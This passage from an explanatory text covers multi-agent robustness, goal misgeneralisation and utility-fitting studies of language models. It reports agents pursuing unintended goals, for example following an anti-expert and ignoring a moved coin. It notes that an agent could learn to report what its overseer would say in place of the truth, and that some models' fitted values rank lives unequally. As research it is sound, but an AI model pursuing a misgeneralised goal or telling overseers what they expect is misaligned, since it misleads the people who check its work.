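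### Preparing for the worst plausible response

A designer can also train a policy against the worst response it might plausibly meet. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, consider a "principal", such as a government that sets taxes, whose policy x₀ is followed by the responses x of several other agents. The principal solves

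max over x₀ of [ min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x) ]

X(x₀) is the set of plausible responses, which Zhao and colleagues define using approximate coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint behaviour in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by switching to a single fixed action. A larger ε covers agents who optimise imperfectly or whose utility functions differ somewhat from what the principal expects. For example, if agents may fall short of their best result by up to 0.1, ε = 0.2 is enough to include them. The principal treats the others as approximate maximisers and makes no assumption about which equilibrium they will choose.

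Finding the worst equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, but the researchers prove that no-regret learning can approximate it efficiently in "smooth" games, where the harm that players' choices can do to the group is limited. In a simulated economy, their method learned a tax policy that raised welfare by up to 15%, even with taxpayers that were not included in training and optimised imperfectly.

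The method suits a government setting taxes better than a cook in Overcooked, because taxpayers can see the tax rates before they respond. In the lever game, neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. If a partner might pull any of the ten levers, the best average a player can guarantee is 0.1, by choosing at random. Preparing for the worst helps in such games only if the designer can rule out some of the partner's possible behaviour.

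### Adversaries that have to be rational

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, suggest ruling out behaviour that no player with the shared goal would choose. They start from adversarial training, the kind of attack and defence that other researchers tried on KataGo. In a cooperative game, the adversary can make the policy fail by ruining the game for both players. The following game illustrates the problem. Both players receive the number in the cell.

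| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Learner plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the learner's payoff will always play E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary also lowers its own payoff in the original game.

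They therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. E fails this test because C and D are both better against any partner. If the learner plays A, the adversary can still play D, which is the best response to B. The learner can improve by playing B more often, until it plays A and B equally often. This guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

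The requirement is a version of the fixed-utility model in which the partner maximises the shared reward but may believe anything about the learner. This rules out sabotage but allows every possible convention.

It would be difficult to check directly whether a neural network meets the requirement, so the method, rational policy gradient, gives each adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to maximise its own reward with the manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator is trained to make the adversary a bad partner for the learner through what the adversary learns by cooperating with the manipulator. The method calculates how a change in the manipulator's policy would alter the adversary's next learning step, and how that step would change the learner's score. In the example, a manipulator that plays B teaches the adversary to play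 D. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

The method produced an adversary for a self-play agent in a small Overcooked kitchen. The agent scored 240 with its usual partner but only 4.6 with the adversary. The agent had learned to coordinate by having both cooks move around each other clockwise, while the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise. Unlike the adversaries used against KataGo, this one had learned a sensible way to cook.

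The method also corrects a misleading measure of diversity. Researchers often produce partners with different conventions by training pairs to score highly together but badly with partners from other pairs. The table shows results for three such methods in the same kitchen.

| Method | Score within a pair | Score across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial diversity** | 240 | 1.25 |
| **CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage** | 220 | 2 |
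| **Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient** | 240 | 240 |

Agents trained with the first two methods blocked the plate dispenser whenever they met an unfamiliar partner, so the methods only seemed to have found incompatible conventions. When trained with rational policy gradient, agents from different pairs cooked together perfectly. A high score in this kitchen therefore doesn't require a rigid convention, although the self-play agent had learned one. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, agents trained with rational policy gradient did nearly as well with partners trained by other methods, while self-play agents often scored close to zero with such partners.

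The results were less consistent in a game where two players collect coins and score when their colours match, but cannot see each other's position. The researchers attacked several agents by searching for rational partners with whom another agent could have done much better. Under this attack, a self-play agent's score fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16. The score of an agent trained with the diversity method used in the kitchen fell from 0.98 to 0.25, even with rational policy gradient. The score of an agent that had trained against this kind of adversary fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

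Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that their training always produces rational adversaries, and the diversity version takes about six times as long as self-play. Their experiments used only trained programs as partners. People sometimes stand still, forget the soup or take a slow route, which may not be a best response to anything. An agent prepared only for rational partners could therefore still do badly with people.

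## An agent that learned to follow its partner instead of its goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps all its skills in a new situation but uses them to achieve the wrong result. This differs from the more familiar failure under distribution shift, in which a policy stops doing anything sensible. It can happen even when the training reward was what the designers wanted. The policy may still look like a player with a utility function, but an analyst who infers that function from the training reward will predict the wrong behaviour.

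### Following an expert and an anti-expert

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example with two players. The agent moves around a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changes from episode to episode, and the agent isn't given it. In training, the agent's partner is an expert program that always visits the spheres in the correct order.

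The experiment grew out of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which explains the scoring. A player gains 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 for each later sphere in the correct order, and loses 1 for each sphere out of order. The order is a cycle, and either direction counts as correct. With n spheres, a random guess is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres, so following the expert is much more reliable. The expert also vanished partway through some training episodes, so the agent had to remember the route. Trained agents could remember routes in landscapes they had never seen, even when a person had demonstrated them.

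Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own rewards and so had the information to notice the problem. The right-hand column below is an illustration calculated from the scoring rule for 20 visits in a game with five spheres.

| Behaviour | Reward in the experiment | Illustration |
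|---|---|---|
| **Following the expert** | about the same as the expert's | 20 |
| **Following the anti-expert** | far worse than a random policy's | −18 |
| **Doing nothing or acting at random** | usually 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, the anti-expert can visit A, C, E, B, D and start again, making every visit after the first wrong. An agent that stood still after its third penalty would finish on −2. The follower does so badly because it is skilled enough to cross the terrain, keep up with its partner and enter every wrong sphere, whereas a clumsier agent would have lost fewer points.

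The researchers didn't set out to produce this behaviour. DeepMind (2022), the company behind the work, describes it as an example that nobody designed, and the post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* says it involved no coaxing. But the earlier project deliberately trained its agents to pay attention to their partner, so the result doesn't show how often agents without that training would learn to follow a partner.

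### Two goals and a rule that fit the training

At least two utility functions fit what the agent did in training:

U_order = (spheres entered in the correct order) − (spheres entered out of order)

U_partner = −(average distance from the partner, or from its route once it has left)

The second function has to include the route because the agent kept going after the expert vanished. A policy that copies the expert closely scores close to the maximum on both functions, so we cannot tell from the training record which one, if either, describes the agent. In the earlier project, agents consistently went around the cycle in the same direction as the expert, although the other direction earned equal reward. This shows that they used the expert's behavior, but a player who cared only about the order would have no reason to reverse direction either.

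The agent might also have no goal and simply follow a rule such as "move towards the partner, and if there is no partner, repeat the last route". Or it might care about the correct order and be certain that its partner knows that order. Since the expert was never wrong in training, the agent would not have been penalised for this certainty, and a completely certain player doesn't learn from penalties.

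The table shows how these four candidates would behave in three tests. Shah and colleagues ran only the test with the wrong order.

| | Partner visits spheres in a wrong order | Partner stays away from all spheres | A new kind of barrier blocks the direct way to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximises U_order and learns from penalties** | soon stops following | explores alone | goes round if the partner is useful |
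| **Maximises U_order, certain that the partner is right** | follows | explores alone | goes round |
| **Maximises U_partner** | follows | follows | goes round |
| **Rule "move towards the partner"** | follows | follows | gets stuck |

So the anti-expert rules out only the first candidate. The barrier must be of a new kind because the training landscapes already contained obstacles, and a rule that couldn't handle those would have earned little reward. The agent's success in new landscapes is evidence against very simple rules, but a large collection of learned reactions could also succeed there.

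If the agent maximises U_partner, offering it more points for the correct order would not change its behaviour, but anyone who controls its partner could lead it anywhere.

### A coin that was always on the right

A better-known case comes from CoinRun, a single-player video game in which a character starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of such levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the agent seems to have picked up most of its coins in passing. Placing the coin at random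 in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, to distinguish the goal "move right" from the goal "reach the wall". The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

That test also revealed a mismatch between the agent's actor, which chooses moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward to help train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. An analyst who used these estimates as the agent's utility function would therefore predict that the agent stops at the wall. Looking inside a system doesn't guarantee a better prediction, because its parts may imply different utility functions, and here neither matched the training reward.

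In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

### What adapting to every shift requires

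The follower fails because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether its partner is right. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about gaps of this sort. A causal model describes which variables in an environment influence which others, and with what probabilities. An intervention changes a variable from outside. It is local if the change doesn't depend on any other variable, as when somebody sets the variable to a fixed value. A mixture applies one of several interventions, each with a given probability.

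A policy oracle takes an intervention σ and returns the policy π_σ that the agent would use, knowing about the change but having had no practice with it. The oracle satisfies a regret bound δ if, for every σ in some set,

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

where π*_σ is the best possible policy after the intervention. (Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy, whereas the poker programs compared themselves with the best single action.) Richens and Everitt prove that if the bound holds for all mixtures of local interventions, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility, using only the oracle's policies. The model is exact when δ = 0, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

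The proof involves finding the mixtures at which the agent switches its choice. In a one-step version of the sphere game, invented here for illustration, the partner points at one of two spheres, and the agent either follows or picks the other. Choosing the correct sphere is worth 1. An expert points correctly 80% of the time and an anti-expert 10%, but the observer doesn't know these numbers.

The observer tells the agent that its partner is an expert, but that with probability 1 − q something will force the partner to point at the wrong sphere. The partner is then right with probability 0.8q, so an optimal agent follows it only when q is above 0.625. The observer lowers q from 1, sees the agent stop following at 0.625, and calculates the expert's accuracy as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. For the anti-expert, the observer instead forces a correct answer with probability 1 − q. The agent starts to follow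 when q falls below 0.556, which gives an accuracy of 1 − 0.5/0.556 = 0.1. Because the two accuracies differ, the observer learns that the kind of partner affects whether it points correctly.

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.02, it may stop following the expert anywhere between q = 0.6125 and q = 0.6375. The observer's estimate then lies between 0.784 and 0.816.

Conversely, a policy from which nobody could extract an approximate causal model must exceed the bound under some shift. An agent that always follows its partner makes the same choice however reliable the partner is, so its choices reveal nothing about that reliability. With an anti-expert, it is right 10% of the time when it could be right 90%, a regret of 0.8. The theorem doesn't identify the shift under which a given policy will exceed the bound, or how likely that shift is. The animal that left every patch after 1.15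 units of time had no model of travel, but it lost nothing as long as journeys stayed the same length.

The theorem shows that a robust agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, not that the agent calculates with one. Richens and Everitt also tested the reconstruction on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how its accuracy depends on the regret bound.

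### The assumption of a fixed utility function

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and the best policy must depend on the environment. An agent that copes with interventions on fewer variables may contain only part of the model. The theorem also doesn't hold in some finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of payoffs and not their average.

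The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence any of the other variables that determine its utility, and this assumption matters more for games. The original sphere game violates it because each move changes where the agent is. Any partner who reacts to what the agent does also violates it, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover endogenous shift. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to decisions that influence the environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan published such an extension in 2025.

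Above all, the observer must know the agent's utility function, and that function must stay the same across all the shifts. Even a small error about the function can make the observer misjudge what the agent believes. Suppose the agent in the pointing game gets a bonus of 0.2 for siding with its partner, and the observer doesn't know this. The agent now follows the expert until q falls to 0.5, so the observer wrongly concludes that the agent believes experts are always right (0.5/0.5 = 1).

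*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without this assumption. In the paper, an agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every shift. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies in every situation used for training. An agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for U in training but, in new situations, is optimal for some other function and performs very badly under U.

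They prove that if training is ambiguous between U and a function that differs substantially from it outside training, a method that may produce any agent that is capable in training may produce one with the wrong goal. In the sphere game, more practice with experts can't guarantee an agent that cares about the order. An occasional anti-expert during training could help, as the randomly placed coins did, because the two goals would then require different actions. The result shows only that a wrong goal is possible. Real training methods favour some policies over others, and the result doesn't identify which.

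Friedl and colleagues apply this to questions that people can't check. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and an engineer's labels determine its reward. Even if every training label is right, the agent's training is consistent with two goals, reporting whether the code is correct and reporting what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers when the code's faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, a robustly capable agent must have learned how its environment works, but it could use that knowledge to pursue either goal. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will report what the engineer would say.

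Their definition of misgeneralisation doesn't restrict the other utility function, so it has the same problem as the fitting claim, and even a program that spins on the spot would count as pursuing the wrong goal. Distinguishing a wrong goal from no goal requires a measure of how goal-directed a policy is.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) treat this as a choice between two explanations. They recorded paths through a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the "device" explanation, each move reacts to the previous move and to whatever is directly ahead. Under the "agent" explanation, the system heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. Each explanation assigns a probability to the path. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to convert these into a probability that the system is an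 agent. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation, and a difference of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs in circles** | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| **Turns whenever it meets a wall** | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| **Goes straight to a balloon** | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| **Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36** | 83.5 | 72.0 |
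| **Moves at random** | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| **Heads for one balloon, then another (one fixed goal)** | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| **The same path, if the goal may change** | 64.5 | 30.3 |

A simple reaction explains the wall-follower's path much better than a desire to avoid walls does. The last two rows matter most for game theory. The device explanation fits better if the agent must have one goal throughout, but the agent explanation fits much better if the goal may change along the way. A system can therefore be clearly goal-directed without having a fixed utility function.

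Langosco and colleagues used the same method to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. They found a probability above 99.9% that a policy was an agent when it kept going to its goal's former location, but only 7% when it had memorised one route and moved randomly everywhere else. They warn that the method needs a sensible list of possible goals, soon requires too much computation in larger environments, and doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents.

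The partner-follower shows why an observer needs a good list of possible goals. An observer who lists only the spheres may classify it as a device, since it heads for none of them in particular. Adding "stay near the partner" might not settle the matter, because that goal is about as simple as the rule "step towards the partner". Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, a thermostat, which people can describe equally simply as reacting to the cold or as trying to keep a room warm.

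MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy against a particular utility function. For a single choice among N actions, the score comes to

max over β of E[ ln π_β(a) − ln(1/N) ]

Here π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), and the average is over the actions the policy actually takes. The score is zero if the utility function predicts those actions no better than a random guess.

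Suppose that the agent in the pointing game always follows its partner, that experts are always right, and that anti-experts are always wrong. If all partners are experts, the goals "choose correctly" and "side with the partner" both score ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two actions. If half of the partners are anti-experts, "side with the partner" still scores 0.69, but "choose correctly" scores 0. The measure can thus detect that the agent has the wrong goal, but an agent that follows by rule and one that wants to follow get the same score, because the measure depends only on actions. MacDermott and colleagues also extend the measure to cases where the utility function is unknown.

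Low scores can also result from a lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared a language model's moves in grid mazes with the optimal moves. The share of optimal moves fell as grids got larger and obstacles denser, and it also fell with distance from the goal in the larger grids. A maximiser that plans long routes poorly would show the same pattern as a system that pursues its goal only weakly.

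*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by measuring a model's relevant abilities first. The score is 1 if the model does as well as those abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks, random stacking gives 10 cm, and the model's skill at measuring and stacking would allow 30 cm. If it builds 25 cm, it scores (25 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skills allow. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

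*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal states. Orseau and colleagues partly agree, since they call their probability subjective and let it depend on what the observer already knows. This matters less to an analyst who wants to predict play, because observers who disagree about whether the follower really wants to be near its partner can still check whether "stay near the partner" predicts where the follower goes when the partner walks away from the spheres.

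## Language models that rank outcomes consistently

A language model is a program trained to continue text and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers don't specify how much value it should place on a kayak or whether it should rank a rise in interest rates as worse than a government shutdown. Researchers have therefore asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that fits the answers. These experiments involve no other player, so the analyst doesn't have to account for partners or work out which equilibrium they have reached with the model.

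### Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 one-sentence outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

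Because the answers vary, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome o is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that every variance is 0.5, so the square root equals 1, and that the means are 1 for receiving $500, 0 for a mug and −0.5 for three hours of editing. The formula gives a probability of 84% that the model picks the money over the mug and 69% that it picks the mug over the editing. It also predicts that the model will pick the money over the editing 93% of the time, even if nobody has asked that question.

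Such predictions are the main test of the fit. The researchers leave some pairs out of the fitting and measure the held-out accuracy, which is the share of those pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers used 8,965 of them to fit 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

Another check is whether a model's preferences contain cycles, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. No utility function can fit a cycle, and a player with such preferences is vulnerable to the money pump described in the first section. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cyclic.

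### Larger models give more consistent answers

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had a held-out accuracy of 92.0%, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across the models, accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability. Cycles became rarer and made up less than 1% of triples in the largest models.

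The more capable models also came closer to satisfying expected utility, which requires the utility of a gamble to equal the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. The researchers tested this with gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The trend held even when the question described an uncertain event and left the model to judge the odds. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

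Some of the fitted rankings were disturbing. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly. They calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b for N units of each good. If two goods have a = 1 but their values of b differ by 2.3, one unit of the good with the higher b is worth as much as ten units of the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

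GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later pose a problem for the fixed-utility model, because they fitted a hyperbolic discount curve well and an exponential one poorly. A hyperbolic curve divides a payment due in n months by 1 + kn. A player with k = 0.1 takes $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, which is worth only $958 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth $455 and $479, so the player prefers to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, it will switch to the smaller one, so its ranking of the same two payments depends on when the analyst asks. The experiment did not test for such a reversal, because the earlier payment was always immediate.

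### Option order, wording and forced choice

The format of the question can make answers look more orderly than they are. A model that always replies "A" picks each outcome in ten of the 20 trials, so it appears indifferent between them. Averaging over both orders stops an option's position from favouring one outcome, but it also hides how much position affects the answers. Held-out accuracy can still be high if position decides only the close comparisons.

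Requiring an "A" or a "B" also makes a model seem to satisfy the completeness axiom, which is part of what the study is testing, because the model can't decline to compare a kayak with a carbon tax. The researchers used average strength of preference as a rough measure of completeness, and acknowledged that decisive answers could still be arbitrary.

Changes of wording affected the rankings less. The researchers repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" for the two options. They also placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities for GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, stayed highly correlated across these variations, so the rankings are unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. However, every variant asked for a choice between two described outcomes.

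The rankings also depend on what a model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may give a low utility to the news that "cancer has been cured" if it believes this has already happened. Because nothing happens after the model answers, the method measures stated preferences. Economists distinguish these from revealed preferences, which they infer from choices that have consequences for the chooser.

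### What a consistency test proves

Economists' standard test for revealed preferences is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A buyer who chooses one basket of goods when another costs no more reveals a preference for the chosen basket. A chain of such choices also reveals a preference for the first basket in the chain over the last. The buyer violates GARP if they later choose the less preferred basket when the preferred one is strictly cheaper.

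Suppose a buyer with $10 buys tea and coffee on two days. On Monday tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Cost of Tuesday's basket on Monday | Cost of Monday's basket on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer 1** | 2 tea, 4 coffee | 4 tea, 2 coffee | $8 | $8 |
| **Buyer 2** | 6 tea, 2 coffee | 2 tea, 6 coffee | $14 | $14 |

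Buyer 1 fails because on each day it spent $10 on one basket when it could have bought the other for $8, and no utility function that always values more tea and coffee fits both purchases. Buyer 2 passes because it could never afford the basket it didn't choose.

A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that a finite set of purchases passes the test exactly when some utility function that increases with each good fits all of them. Passing therefore establishes the fitting claim, with a sensible restriction on the function. It doesn't show that the function is unique or will predict the next purchase. Buyer 2 might have followed the rule "spend $6 on whatever is cheaper and $4 on the other" without comparing any baskets.

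A short test is also easy to pass. In this example, a buyer fails only by spending more than two thirds of its money on the more expensive good on both days. A buyer that split its money at random, with every split equally likely, would pass eight times in nine. A pass is meaningful only if the test includes many purchases with overlapping budgets. This is why Mazeika and colleagues put little weight on earlier findings that language models chose rationally in a handful of budgeting problems. A test with thousands of comparisons, like the one in their own study, is much harder to pass by luck.

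### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such a ranking predicts anything outside the questionnaire. For each of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, they fitted a separate ranking in each of four domains. Three domains concerned saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth consisted of American policy proposals.

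The fits had a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and domain fell below 88.9%. The rankings also made basic sense, since saving more members of the same group almost always ranked higher than saving fewer.

The models then entered writing competitions. Each had to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or translate a Chinese passage. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two resulting pieces without seeing the promised outcome, and a majority vote decided the winner.

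If the ranking described what the model was trying to achieve, the better prize should have produced better work. The researchers also ran comparisons to check that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could notice the difference. The table shows how often the first version won, excluding ties.

| First version against second version | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
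| **High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome** | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| **High-ranked outcome against funding for a children's hospital** | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| **Plea to try hard against no plea** | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| **"You are world-class" against "you are skilled"** | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| **Harmful cause against no stated cause** | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcome did not produce clearly better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while pleas to try hard did in 25. The pleas also led the models to write longer essays, abstracts and incident reports and use rarer words. The choice of outcome had no reliable effect on any feature the researchers measured. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

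### What the null result rules out

The experiment is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The judges declared a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs. At the top of the interval, 53.6%, the high-ranked outcome would win about 25 of every 100 pairs, lose about 21 and tie 54. There might also be an effect only when the difference in utility is large. Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs into ten groups by that difference. The group with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rates didn't rise steadily across the groups, and the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero.

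A defender of the fixed-utility model could reply that even a perfect maximiser need not work harder for a better prize. Suppose a player chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of winning. If effort costs it e² and the prize is worth V, it maximises

e · V − e²

and chooses e = V/2. It chooses 0.6 for a prize worth 1.2 and 0.2 for a prize worth 0.4. But if effort costs nothing, it chooses 1 for any prize with a positive value. Most of the low-ranked outcomes still saved a person or an animal, so a player with free effort might have done its best in both versions and won half the time.

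Two other results count against this reply. A plea to try harder improved the models' work, which should not have happened if they had already been doing their best to win money for the children's hospital. The policy proposals also included some that the models probably rated as worse than nothing, such as a total ban on abortion, which most of them ranked last or close to last. A maximiser that wanted to prevent a ban would have written badly on purpose. Yet larger differences in utility didn't clearly predict more wins in any domain, including policy.

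Disbelief is harder to rule out. A model that thinks the sponsor is fictional has no reason to work harder for it, whatever its preferences. Harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, so the models were not simply ignoring the sentence about funding. An agent that wanted the harmful project to fail would behave this way, but so would a model with a learned reaction to harmful-sounding requests. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. An experiment in which the model could verify the payment would help distinguish disbelief from a lack of motivation.

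Zhou and Ackerman conclude that rankings obtained by this method don't act as incentives, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports the first claim only for the quality of these seven models' written work, and preferences can influence behaviour in other ways. According to their summary, a related paper by Slama and colleagues (2026) found that preferences predicted which causes a model recommended for donations and what it refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. For example, a model may well recommend the charity it ranks higher but write equally good appeals for both.

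### Choosing a task and then doing it

Stated choices are weak evidence partly because the model doesn't have to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one. (This is not the Wang who attacked KataGo.) They argue that some earlier studies of "revealed" preferences didn't actually measure them. For instance, telling a model that it controls a runaway trolley still gives it only a hypothetical choice.

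The models made systematic choices. They were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions of a job when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, which means that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. As in *Utility Engineering*, preference cycles were rarer in more capable models.

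This study also measured the effect of position instead of averaging it away. The probability that a model picks option A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + α)))

where β_A and β_B measure how attractive the two tasks are and α measures the pull of the first position. With α = 1, a model picks the first of two equally attractive tasks 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues found large position effects in several models and removed them from their scores. The scores therefore describe what a model would choose if position didn't matter, and an analyst who wants to predict its next choice also needs α.

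Because the model has to do the task it picks, its choices are more than stated preferences, but they don't show that it is pursuing a goal. Nearly every model's favourite questions were those the researchers had written to elicit what models write when they are free to write anything, which the researchers call "leisure". A rule of thumb such as "pick the question whose answer comes most readily" would produce the same choices. The rule and a taste for leisure would lead to different choices if the more familiar answer led to extra work later.

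### A stable order with unstable strengths

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and their risk. A language model assigns a score u to every possible next word or symbol and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Economists have long used the same formula for human choices, where u is a utility they have to estimate. In models whose internals are public, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores for "A" and "B" directly.

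The evidence for a stable ranking was strong. The models almost never preferred an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk, they ranked investments without cycles, and they responded smoothly to small changes in return and risk. All twelve were averse to risk, but to different degrees, which matters to anyone who delegates a decision to them. For example, suppose a model values an investment at r − λs², where r is the average return, s is the standard deviation and λ measures aversion to risk. If one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, the model chooses the first if λ is above 2.33 and the second if it is below.

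The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable. Moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. Suppose a model picks X over Y 60% of the time, and adding a bad third option lowers this to 45%. The model now favours Y, although neither X nor Y has changed. If it had started at 95%, the same proportional change in odds would have lowered this only to about 91%, which would be hard to notice. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of preferences stays fairly stable and changes only when a model is nearly indifferent between options. They required models to answer immediately with a single symbol, so models that reason before choosing might do better or worse.

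This largely reconciles the evidence for and against stable preferences. Held-out accuracy and tests for cycles depend mostly on order, and the models do well on order. Wang and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences, so agreement on order may also depend on the kind of choice.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, report a more severe failure in a different task. They gave six models a description of a user and asked how much that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the user indifferent between two offers. If a user would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the second should have to become $100 cheaper to be equally attractive. The models' answers to the two kinds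 of question still disagreed after averaging over repeated calls, and no single set of dollar values could fit both.

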